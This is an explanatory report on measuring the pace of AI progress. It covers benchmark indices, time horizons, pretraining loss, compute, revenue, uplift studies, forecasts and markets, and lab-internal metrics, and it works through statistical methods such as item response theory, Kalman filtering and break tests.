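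For the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results matter for the speed of AI research because choosing what to work on is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug. A time horizon of a working week is therefore little evidence of how well models can do that kind of work.

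The time horizon is therefore most useful as a trend across many models. A single new reading deserves much less weight, especially when it is longer than the longest tasks in the test.

### A blind indicator at work: pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is precise and available early, but it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's curve.

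In his examples, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The first came out in June 2024 and the last in February 2025. Ten points in eight months is about the normal pace of the frontier, but someone watching only the loss would have seen almost no progress.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

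| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four, yet o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. A monitor who knew only GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would have seen the index rise by 10 points as the loss fell by 0.028. Because o3's loss is only 0.002 below GPT-4o's, that ratio would have led the monitor to predict a gain of less than one point over GPT-4o, but the actual gain was 22. At 14 points a year, that error equals about a year and a half of progress.

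The missing progress happened after pretraining, so detecting it requires a second indicator that covers that stage. Measuring the loss more accurately would not have helped. The loss is still useful as an early signal, but companies can change it by altering how they arrange training or format the test text. Each company also calculates it with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not the levels.

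### Chips, data centres and revenue

Computing power is hard to hide because data centres need land, permits and a lot of electricity, chip makers report their sales, and satellites can photograph the building sites. Spending also partly reflects what companies expect. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay that sets out a fast and a slow scenario, lists continued growth in data-centre spending as one sign of the fast one, partly because it reflects the confidence of people who know more than the public does.

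A count of chips doesn't measure how much work companies get out of them. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Public estimates of the computing used to train a particular model can also be wrong. Kaplan wrote that those for Claude models had typically been too high, and that better algorithms explained most of the recent growth in capability. Hardware is therefore an early indicator of how much computing companies will have available, but a rather poor predictor of how good their models will be.

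Chip rental prices provide a little evidence about how fast algorithms are improving. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reasons that rents should rise if algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly, because each chip becomes more valuable. He saw signs that this might be happening. A shortage of memory or electricity would also raise rents, so we can't identify the cause from the price alone.

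Revenue is useful as an indicator because customers are spending their own money. Developers can't raise it by training a model for a test, and auditors check the accounts of listed companies. But total revenue can still give a misleading picture of the field. Todd noticed that the revenue of frontier companies seemed to be accelerating, but traced this to Anthropic, which had been growing faster than OpenAI and had just caught up with it. Once the faster-growing company is as large as its rival, its growth may slow towards the average. Revenue also depends on prices, and it leaves out the work that a developer's models do for the developer. If AI sped up AI research before it changed much else, revenue would be one of the last indicators to reflect it.

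### Measuring uplift

Uplift studies come closer to measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development. The cleanest method is a randomised trial. A developer lists tasks, and researchers randomly choose the ones on which AI is allowed, then compare how long the two groups of tasks take. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source programmers took about 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

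In a later follow-up by METR, developers using AI worked at between 1.04 and 1.2 times normal speed. METR considers these figures too low and gives two reasons in its progress report. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others left out the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

Suppose AI makes a programmer three times as fast on half of their work, measured by how long it takes without AI, and 1.1 times as fast on the other half. The true overall speed-up is 2/(1/3 + 1/1.1), or about 1.6. If the programmer keeps the first half out of the trial, the trial measures only 1.1. As AI improves, people will want to keep more tasks out, so the trial will become less reliable as its results become more important.

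Many developers also began to run several AI agents at once, so time per job no longer measures their productivity. A developer who runs three agents on three jobs and finishes them all in two hours has spent two hours on each job by the clock, but only two hours in total. METR has been looking at other methods, including automatic analysis of the records coding agents leave.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI to fill one in. But the early-2025 trial gives strong reason to doubt that people can judge their own speed. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared survey and trial evidence. Respondents to an Anthropic survey in April had reported an average coding speed-up of 4 times, far above anything in METR's trials. The survey covered different people using newer models, so some of the difference may be real.

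This disagreement can shift a forecast by 20 months. The group forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the simple version of their method, the quantity "uplift minus one" doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift when the Automated Coder arrives at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. Starting from the trial's upper figure of 1.2, it would take about 33 months, and starting from the survey's 4, about 13.

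A survey could still measure growth correctly if respondents always exaggerate to the same degree. Anthropic's staff reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, but enthusiasm about a new model could easily make them exaggerate more.

Counts of output can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code as before, but cautions that this overstates the gain in productivity. AI can easily write long programs, and a longer program isn't necessarily better.

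Staff opinion becomes more important when a model saturates the available tests. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes. These employees were knowledgeable and may well have been right, but 16 opinions are weak evidence for so large a question, and the employees had an interest in the result.

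### Forecasters and markets

An expert panel can cover things that no test measures. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and people with strong forecasting records about the next six months, the next year and the next five years. According to *Beyond benchmarks*, an article by Mogensen and Stockton based on an interview with Ajeya Cotra, LEAP's questions include whether firms will say that AI has slowed their hiring and whether an AI could organise an event in the real world. Cotra likes the format because people explain the worldviews behind their answers and everyone can later check who was right.

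Most of that checking relies on the near-term questions, which also show how wrong even good forecasters can be. Cotra came third in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025, then found within two months that her forecast for 2026 was much too low. Panel members mostly read the same public evidence, so surveying more people won't reveal what a company has kept private.

A *prediction market* lets people bet on future events. A typical contract pays a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. Prices change within minutes of news, and people with private information have a reason to trade on it. The exchange Polymarket, for example, has offered a market on which company will top a public leaderboard at the end of the month. Price changes in such a market can be an early sign of a coming release.

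Prices of prediction-market contracts on distant events are harder to interpret as probabilities. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest, a contract with an even chance of paying $1 in four years is worth about 43 cents, not 50. Wrong prices may also persist because few people will tie up their money for years to correct them. Traders also bet on what the contract's rules will count, which may differ from the event a reader cares about. A market about a leaderboard has the same faults as the leaderboard, and a contract on "AGI" can pay out on a definition that few researchers would accept.

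Bond and share prices involve far more money. The argument for watching interest rates comes from a standard equation in economics:

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and γ describes how strongly they prefer to spread it evenly over time. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If they expected AI to raise growth to 10%, it would be 11%, because few people save for a future in which they will be much richer. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that fear of extinction would raise rates too, since saving is pointless for someone who doesn't expect to be alive. They took the low long-term rates of the time as evidence that investors expected neither outcome soon.

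Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examines bond yields over shorter periods, around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, a fall means that investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. That would be a surprising response to an impressive new model, unless investors had expected an even better one. Yields could also fall because workers who fear for their jobs save more, an effect the equation above leaves out. The sample contains few releases, and inflation and government borrowing move yields far more often than AI does.

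Asset prices are useful evidence of what investors believe, but a poor guide to present AI capability. A large, lasting rise in long-term real interest rates with no other obvious cause would deserve attention. A chip maker's share price depends on expected profits, so it would fall if a strong competitor appeared, however fast AI was improving.

### What only the labs can see

Most of these indicators describe models that the public can use. Companies publish benchmark scores when it suits them, usually with a release. Cotra worries that a company could keep a much stronger model to itself and sell something only slightly ahead of its rivals. Mogensen and Stockton note that the leading company in the *AI 2027* scenario does this.

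If a company's best released model lags its best internal one by a constant amount of time, public results understate the current level of capability but show the correct rate of progress. A changing lag distorts the rate as well. If internal progress runs at v points a year and the lag grows by s years per year, public progress runs at only v(1 − s). For example, if v is 14 and the lag grows from two months to five over a year, s is 0.25 and public progress appears to slow to 10.5 points a year. If the lag shrinks back to two months over the following year, public progress appears to speed up to 17.5 points a year, although internal progress stayed at 14 throughout and only the timing of releases changed.

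Cotra suggests that companies publish their highest internal scores at fixed dates, perhaps every three months. She would also like to know what share of the changes to a company's code were both written and reviewed by AI. People are mostly not involved in those changes. Companies often say how much of their code AI writes, but a person may still check every line.

Companies may regard such figures as trade secrets. They could give the figures to an outside body that publishes only an industry total, although Cotra notes that with so few companies, people would guess which company was which. They could instead report confidentially to a government agency, as banks do to their regulators. Cotra prefers open publication because she doubts that a small agency could interpret changing evidence fast enough or issue a warning the public would believe.

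In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered three measures and a snapshot of the company's own figures. It came out days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

- **The share of AI research and development done by AI.** Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the main figure. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the concern is a shift from AI that collaborates with people to AI that leads, by making larger decisions such as which direction research should take.
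- **Oversight of AI agents.** This covers how well Anthropic can watch what agents do on its systems and intervene. It matters more as agents hand parts of their work to dozens of others.
- **The allocation of computing power.** For the week of 13 to 20 July, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives about 6% of research computing for safety work and about 12% for research driven by AI.

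The 26% is a share of the work and the 12% is a share of the computing, so the two figures don't contradict each other. A bigger concern is that Anthropic decides what counts as "leading" and what counts as safety. Another company could define the words differently, and any company could improve its figures by relabelling projects. The figures also come from one week in July, which may not be typical. The measures will be much more informative once they have been taken several times using the same definitions. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them, which would help.

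Computing is probably the easiest of the three to verify, and it is needed to interpret the others. METR had estimated that AI itself caused about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half after allowing for the growth in computing. It models software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing available for experiments. In this model, doubling both doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. The exact exponents are uncertain, but a measure of uplift that ignores computing can overstate AI's contribution.

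Outsiders with good access can combine several kinds of internal evidence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR had staff interviews and about 11 weeks of company data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR takes no payment for such work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic aimed its redactions at details that could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and even with full access, researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

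### Putting together a small panel

Nobody needs to follow everything in the table. Five or six indicators are enough for most purposes if they fail in different ways. Suppose that each of n indicators has a typical error of σ, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

Averaging five indicators whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 only reduces the error to 0.92σ, where σ is the error of a single indicator. Averaging two with unrelated errors reduces it to 0.71σ. Adding a third or fourth coding benchmark therefore achieves little, while adding a measure of computing or of work handed over to AI can help a lot, even if it is noisier. These figures assume that the indicators measure the same thing in the same units, which real ones rarely do, but averaging still does little to reduce errors that the indicators share.

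At least one indicator should be hard to game. Good candidates are audited revenue and installed computing capacity, which are difficult or illegal to fake, and scores on a set of tasks that the testers keep secret and replace regularly. At least one indicator should come from inside the labs, preferably reported on fixed dates and with definitions that an outsider has checked. Either the highest internal benchmark score each quarter or the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews would work.

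A small team might reasonably track a capability index, time horizons on long private tasks, computing capacity, revenue and one of those internal figures, and use LEAP's short-term forecasts to check its own expectations. When an indicator becomes less informative, the team should run its replacement alongside it for a while, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of switching indicators for a change in AI.

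The team should also write down in advance how it would interpret disagreements between indicators. If the loss is flat while the index rises, reinforcement learning is the likely source of the progress. If benchmark scores jump but people delegate no more work to AI, developers may have trained for the tests, or organisations may be slow to change, and a trial on new tasks can help show which. If the gap between internal and public scores widens, companies are holding models back for longer, and the public trend needs correcting before anyone uses it to estimate the speed of progress.

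## Estimating the current level and speed of progress

On 1 September 2026, the newest record on the Epoch Capabilities Index was twelve weeks old. More than a dozen models had come out since then without beating it, and testers had run them on different sets of benchmarks. Estimating how capable frontier models were that day, or how fast capabilities were improving, therefore required a common scale for results from different tests and a rule for combining results from different dates.

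### Comparing models that took different tests

In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 2-70B scored 70% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath. Neither model has a score on the other's test, and comparing the percentages directly would put Llama 2 ahead. The two models can instead be compared through GPT-4, which scored 92% on GSM8K but only 1% on the contest-style OTIS Mock AIME, where GPT-5 scored 87%. So the contest problems are much harder than the word problems, and GPT-5 is far ahead of GPT-4, which is ahead of Llama 2.

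*Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, turns this kind of reasoning into numbers. The chance that model i passes item j is

P = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the item's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. In the ECI, each "item" is a whole benchmark and P is the model's predicted score on it.

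Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope a of 0.1, and a model scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Under the formula, the model's capability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 20 points harder. If a second model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a third scores 50% on the hard one, the third is 20 points more capable than the second, even though they have no test in common.

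A benchmark's slope determines how well it distinguishes between models near its difficulty level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13. ARC-AGI is therefore better for ranking models close to 145, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

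Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the combination of values that best reproduces the observed scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, which is normal for this kind of data. The fit did not use release dates or computing power, so the steady rise in ability it found over time was not built into the method.

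Benchmark scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original paper's scale, GPT-5 scored about 2.6. Because Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, new results can shift the scores of old models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier Epoch dataset and 153.1 in the September 2026 one, so anyone who tracks the index should keep dated copies.

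In November 2026 Epoch changed its fitting method to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly, as Álvarez and Barry explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026). The new version produces a range of plausible values for each model and reports the average with a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes give little information about how capable a model is.

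Perfect scores are still hard to handle because the formula never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch counts anything above 99.9% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) pointed out the effect of this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% taken by itself places a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% places it 46 points above. A model's other scores limit the effect, but less so for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores and the fewest hard tests to balance them.

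A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Adding several coding benchmarks to the index would therefore raise Claude's score even if Claude hadn't changed. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

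### How central banks estimate the present

Economists have long had to estimate the current state of the economy from late and incomplete data. The United States publishes its first official figure for a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after the quarter ends. Until then, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta publishes an estimate from its GDPNow model, which it updates several times a month. The model estimates 13 components of GDP, such as consumer spending and house building, from the available monthly data and adds them up. The result is a *nowcast*, an estimate of a current quantity made before its official measurement is available.

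Many nowcasts use a *dynamic factor model*, which treats each indicator as a noisy reflection of a common condition that nobody observes directly:

x_i,t = λ_i f_t + e_i,t

Here x_i,t is indicator i in month t, f_t is the common condition, λ_i is how strongly the indicator follows it, and e_i,t is everything else that moves the indicator. A second equation describes how f usually changes from month to month. If the factory figures run to March and the trade figures stop in January, the model estimates f for March from the factory figures and uses it to predict the missing trade figures. The model can combine monthly and quarterly series because a series contributes nothing in months when it has no value.

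When a new figure arrives, the nowcast moves by

change in nowcast = weight × (actual figure − expected figure)

Suppose the nowcast for growth is 2.0%, and the model expects retail sales to rise 0.3%, but they rise 0.7%. With a weight of 0.5 on the 0.4-point difference, the nowcast rises to 2.2%. If sales had risen by exactly 0.3%, it would have stayed at 2.0%. The weight is small for noisy figures and for those that mostly repeat what earlier releases showed.

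This rule is worth applying to AI. A new model that sets a record but only matches the trend is no reason to raise the estimated speed of progress, while a model that is released on schedule but falls below the trend is a reason to lower it.

Other parts of the economists' method are harder to apply to AI. Statistical agencies publish on fixed dates, while AI companies choose when to release a model. Economists can also estimate the weights from decades of monthly data and later check the nowcast against an official GDP figure. AI capability has no such figure. A monitor can check whether its estimate predicted the next index score, but the index may have the same errors as the estimate.

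### A model with a level and a slope

The simplest useful model of AI progress has two unknown quantities, the present level L and the present slope s, in points a year. If Δ is the time in years since the last reading,

L_t = L_t−1 + Δs_t−1 + u_t

s_t = s_t−1 + v_t

y_t = L_t + e_t

In the first equation, the level rises at the current speed, apart from an occasional one-off movement u. In the second, the speed can drift by v. In the third, the observed score y equals the true level plus a measurement error e. Statisticians call this system a *state-space model*. An ordinary straight-line fit is the special case in which u and v are always zero, so the speed never changes and old readings count as much as new ones.

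The *Kalman filter*, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960 and which navigation systems still use, updates the two estimates each time a reading arrives. It also keeps track of how uncertain they are. Let A be the variance (the squared typical error) of the level estimate, B the variance of the slope estimate and C their covariance, which is positive when the two estimates tend to be too low together. Let U, V and R be the variances of u, v and e. The filter first predicts where things should stand on the date of the new reading:

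L⁻ = L + Δs

A⁻ = A + 2ΔC + Δ²B + U

C⁻ = C + ΔB

B⁻ = B + V

It then compares the prediction with the score and moves both estimates by part of the difference:

new level = L⁻ + [A⁻/(A⁻ + R)] × (y − L⁻)

new slope = s + [C⁻/(A⁻ + R)] × (y − L⁻)

These weights are the same as the nowcaster's. The score measures only the level, but the update also changes the slope estimate, because a slope set too low would have made the predicted level too low. After the update, A becomes A⁻R/(A⁻ + R), C becomes C⁻R/(A⁻ + R), and B becomes B⁻ − (C⁻)²/(A⁻ + R).

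### One update by hand

Suppose the index three months ago was estimated at 160 and rising 14 points a year. The level estimate has a variance of 2 (a typical error of 1.4 points), the slope estimate has a variance of 16 (a typical error of 4 points a year), and the two errors are unrelated. Let U and V be 1 and R be 4.

The predicted level is 160 + 14/4 = 163.5. Its variance is 2 + 16/16 + 1 = 4, and its covariance with the speed is 16/4 = 4. A new model scores 169.5, which is 6 points above the prediction. The weights for the level and the speed are both 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, so the estimated level rises by 3 points to 166.5, and the estimated speed rises from 14 to 17 points a year.

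Before the score arrived, the difference between the actual and predicted scores had a variance of 8. The filter divides the 6-point difference among the sources of that variance in proportion to how much each contributed.

| Explanation | Variance | Share of the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| The old level estimate was too low | 2 | 1.5 points |
| Progress was faster than estimated during the quarter | 1 | 0.75 points |
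| The level made a one-off jump | 1 | 0.75 points |
| The score was too high by chance | 4 | 3 points |

The first and third rows are the "higher level" part, and the second is the "faster slope" part. A rate of 0.75 points a quarter equals 3 points a year. Half of the surprise counts as noise, at least for now.

The example is close to what happened in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 and the September trend had pointed to about 168. With the variances used here, that score would have justified raising the estimated speed by about a fifth, though a headline could have described it as several months of progress overnight. If a second model in the example had also scored 169.5 within days, the level estimate would have risen by another point and the share attributed to noise would have shrunk to 2 points. This calculation treats the errors of the two scores as independent, which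 overstates the evidence from the second score when both models took many of the same tests.

A second score three months later would be much more informative. The filter now predicts that it will be 166.5 + 17/4 = 170.75. The table shows three cases that would each have produced the first score of 169.5, and the second score each would produce if it were measured without error.

| What had really happened | Second score | New level estimate | New slope estimate |
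|---|---|---|---|
| The first score was lucky | 167 | 168.7 | 14.6 a year |
| A one-off jump of 6 points | 173 | 172.0 | 18.4 a year |
| The speed had risen to 38 a year | 179 | 175.3 | 22.3 a year |

In the first case, the estimated speed is nearly back at 14. In the second, the pace never changed, so the estimate is too high for a while. In the third, it is still far too low. The filter assumes that speed drifts a little at a time, so it responds slowly to a sudden change in speed and can register a jump as faster progress. Distinguishing a jump from a change in speed requires a formal break test.

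The result also depends on the chosen variances. Epoch AI's intervals help in choosing R. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder of June 2026, ran from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a typical error of about 2 points and an R of about 4. With a typical error of 1 point, the same 6-point surprise would have raised the estimated speed to 18.8 points a year, and with an error of 3 points, only to 15.8. U and V are harder to choose because a statistician would normally estimate them from past data, and thirteen record-setting models are too few to show reliably how often the speed changes. A monitor should therefore run the filter with several plausible values and publish the range of results.

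When no reading arrives, the filter makes its prediction and skips the update. In this example, the typical error in the estimated level grows from 1.4 to 2.8 points after six months without a reading. This growing uncertainty describes a quiet period better than a flat line at the last record does.

Other indicators can enter the same model, each with its own equation. A time horizon, for instance, enters as a logarithm, and each doubling counts as about 5 index points. METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a typical error of about 4.6 points, or nearly one doubling, which gives an error variance R of about 21. If the predicted level has a variance of 4, the weight is 4/(4 + 21), or 0.16, so a horizon twice as long as expected would raise the estimated level by only 0.8 points.

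### Choices that change the answer

Most published trends use only models that set a record on release. This is a sensible way to describe the frontier, but record scores are partly luck. If three companies have equally capable models and each score has a typical error of 2 points, the best score will be 1.7 points too high on average. With ten companies, it will be 3.1 points too high. Going from three competitors to ten can therefore raise the record by 1.4 points, about five weeks of normal progress, even if no model is more capable.

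Records also depend on which versions of a model count. Several of OpenAI's records belong to "Pro" versions, which use more computing power on each answer. A straight line through Epoch AI's thirteen record holders rises 14.2 points a year, or 13.2 if OpenAI's Pro versions are excluded. The higher figure describes the best performance available at any price, while the lower one is closer to what most users had.

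The alternative is to include all major releases. A run of good models that fall short of the record would then show a slowdown, which a records-only series can't show until the next record arrives. But the estimate then describes typical new models rather than the frontier, and it changes when companies release more small, cheap models. In the Kalman filter, a monitor could handle this by using a separate level for each company and the same slope for all of them.

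Analysts also have to choose between one value per release and one per day. With one per release, months with more releases count for more. Epoch AI has tried two daily versions. One carries the latest record forward until a new model beats it, and the other draws a straight line between one record and the next. The straight line avoids the artificial steps of the first version, but it requires the next record, which did not yet exist on 1 September 2026. It can therefore describe past progress but can't estimate the current level.

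Daily values also make the dataset look larger than it is. Epoch's thirteen records cover a period of 636 days, and software that treats each day as an independent measurement will report an uncertainty about seven times too small. Epoch found that its broad conclusions about acceleration held whether it used only the records, the main numbered releases of three leading companies, or either kind of daily data. A monitor should make the same comparison and distrust any result that appears in only one version of the data.

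The estimate also depends on the date assigned to each score. Suppose that Anthropic had Fable 5.2 working two months before its release. Its score of 174 should then be dated to early September, when the trend was at about 166, which puts it 8 points above the trend instead of 6. If every model has the same two-month delay, the speed of progress doesn't change, but the internal frontier is 2.3 points above the public one. Outsiders seldom know when a model was first working, so they usually have to estimate the public frontier and state the assumed delay separately.

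### Whether "twice as fast" means anything

These calculations all treat an index point as a fixed quantity, like a degree of temperature, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. Benchmark scores show that one model is better than another, but not by how much in any natural unit. The equal spacing of index points comes from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. A differently shaped curve would keep the models in much the same order but change the distances between them.

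Suppose the highest score on the index rises from 140 to 150 in one year and from 150 to 170 in the next, so progress measured in points is twice as fast in the second year. If every 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the same models' time horizons might go from 1 hour to 4 hours and then to 64, and the gain in hours is twenty times as large in the second year. If the three levels were relabeled 0, 1 and 2, progress would be steady. All three scales rank the models in the same order.

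Real models show the same problem. Measured in hours of METR's time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier AI progress combined, which seems implausible. On the ECI, the step was 5 points, a fifth of the rise since Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Changes in the tests can distort the scale further. Many newer benchmarks test multi-step reasoning, and they spread from 2024 onwards, just as companies began to train models for that skill. The index may have shifted towards what the new models did best, which could explain part of the apparent acceleration.

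Epoch AI says the scale is linear in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. This claim describes how the scale is meant to work, so it needs support from other evidence.

The spacing of Ho and colleagues' ability scores is useful for predicting test results. They fitted a line from the scores to the logarithm of METR's time horizons using about 60% of the models, and it explained 85% of the variation among the rest. When the same exercise was done with each of the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data, the median was 62%. In their statistical model, gaining ten points anywhere on the scale multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. But equal steps in score don't necessarily bring equal gains in scientific or economic value.

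Another reply is to convert points into time. Kimi K3, a Chinese model of July 2026, scored 157.3. The frontier had first passed that level on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. This lag would be the same on any scale that kept the scores in the same order, because it depends only on that order and on dates. The conversion is less reliable for the newest records. Saying that Fable 5.2 was five months ahead of schedule requires extending the old trend to scores that no earlier model had reached, and the result depends on the scale, because a trend that is straight in index points will be curved on another scale. The claim that progress is "twice as fast" also depends on the scale, because it compares the time models took to cover different stretches of it.

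Epoch AI found that the ECI sped up by about 90% from April 2024 and METR's time horizons by about 40% from October 2024. The agreement between the two scales is evidence that something changed, but the size of the change is uncertain because the estimates differ so much. The scales also share possible sources of error, since both rely on S-shaped curves and on tasks that a computer can mark. In addition, the longer tasks in METR's collection may separate models more sharply than the short ones, which would steepen the trend at about the same time. Pretraining loss has natural units and avoids these problems, but it can't settle whether progress accelerated because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the most likely cause of the acceleration.

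The objection therefore holds against "twice as capable", which has no clear meaning on any of these scales. It is weaker against "twice as fast" if that means models are reaching new scores in half the time the earlier trend implied, and if the speed-up also appears on a scale built in another way. A monitor can report speed in points a year for forecasting, and months ahead of or behind earlier models for readers who want a figure that stays the same when the scale changes.

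## Detecting a break in the trend

Suppose a capability index rises by 3.5 points a quarter for three years and then by 7 points a quarter. An analyst who refits a straight line after every reading will barely notice the change. Even with no measurement error, three quarters at the faster rate raise the fitted slope only from 3.5 to 3.9 points a quarter. The latest reading is 10.5 points above the old trend but only 6 above the refitted line, because the line has tilted towards it. The forecast for the next quarter is 9 points too low.

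The analyst could instead keep the old line and attribute the high readings to chance. This is reasonable for one high reading but less so with each additional one. Both approaches assume that a single trend fits all the data. A break test measures how much the fit improves when the trend is allowed to change.

### Jumps, faster progress and growing acceleration

A *level shift* is a one-off jump, after which progress continues at the old rate. A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate. With *growing curvature* the rate keeps rising, so no single new rate describes the data. If y is the index, t is time and τ is the date of the break, the formulas are

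level shift: y = a + bt, plus a constant c after τ

slope change: y = a + bt, plus d(t − τ) after τ

growing curvature: y = a + bt + qt²

The table starts from a speed of 14 points a year and shows how long each further 42 points would take.

| What happens today | First 42 points | Next 42 points | Next 42 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| The index jumps by 6 points | 2.6 years | 3 years | 3 years |
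| The speed doubles to 28 points a year | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| The speed starts to rise by 14 points a year, every year | 1.6 years | 1 year | 0.8 years |

In AI, a level shift could come from a single discovery, an unusually large training run, or a company's decision to release a model it had been holding back. A level shift brings every later milestone forward by the same five months or so. A slope change needs a lasting cause, such as a new training method that keeps producing gains. We would expect growing curvature if AI sped up AI research and the resulting better AI sped it up further. Growing curvature matters most of the three but is also the easiest to miss, because for the first year and a half it looks much like a doubling of the slope.

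The shape of a trend depends on the scale, so analysts should choose a scale, such as hours of time horizon or the logarithm of those hours, before testing for a break.

### Looking back with segmented regression

The simplest break test dates from 1960 and bears the name of the economist Gregory Chow. The analyst names a date, fits one line to all the data, then fits separate lines to the data before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

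F = [(S₁ − S₂)/k] / [S₂/(n − 2k)]

Here S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two lines, n is the number of readings, and k = 2 is the number of parameters in each line (a level and a slope). Suppose 24 quarterly readings give S₁ = 150 and S₂ = 100. Then F = (50/2)/(100/20) = 5. If there were no break, F would exceed 3.5 about one time in twenty, so the break looks real.

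That conclusion holds only if the analyst chose the date for a reason independent of the data, such as the release of the first reasoning model. An analyst who tries every date and reports the best one has many chances to find a break by luck. In a common version of the test, the required value of F then rises to nearly 6, which the same data do not reach.

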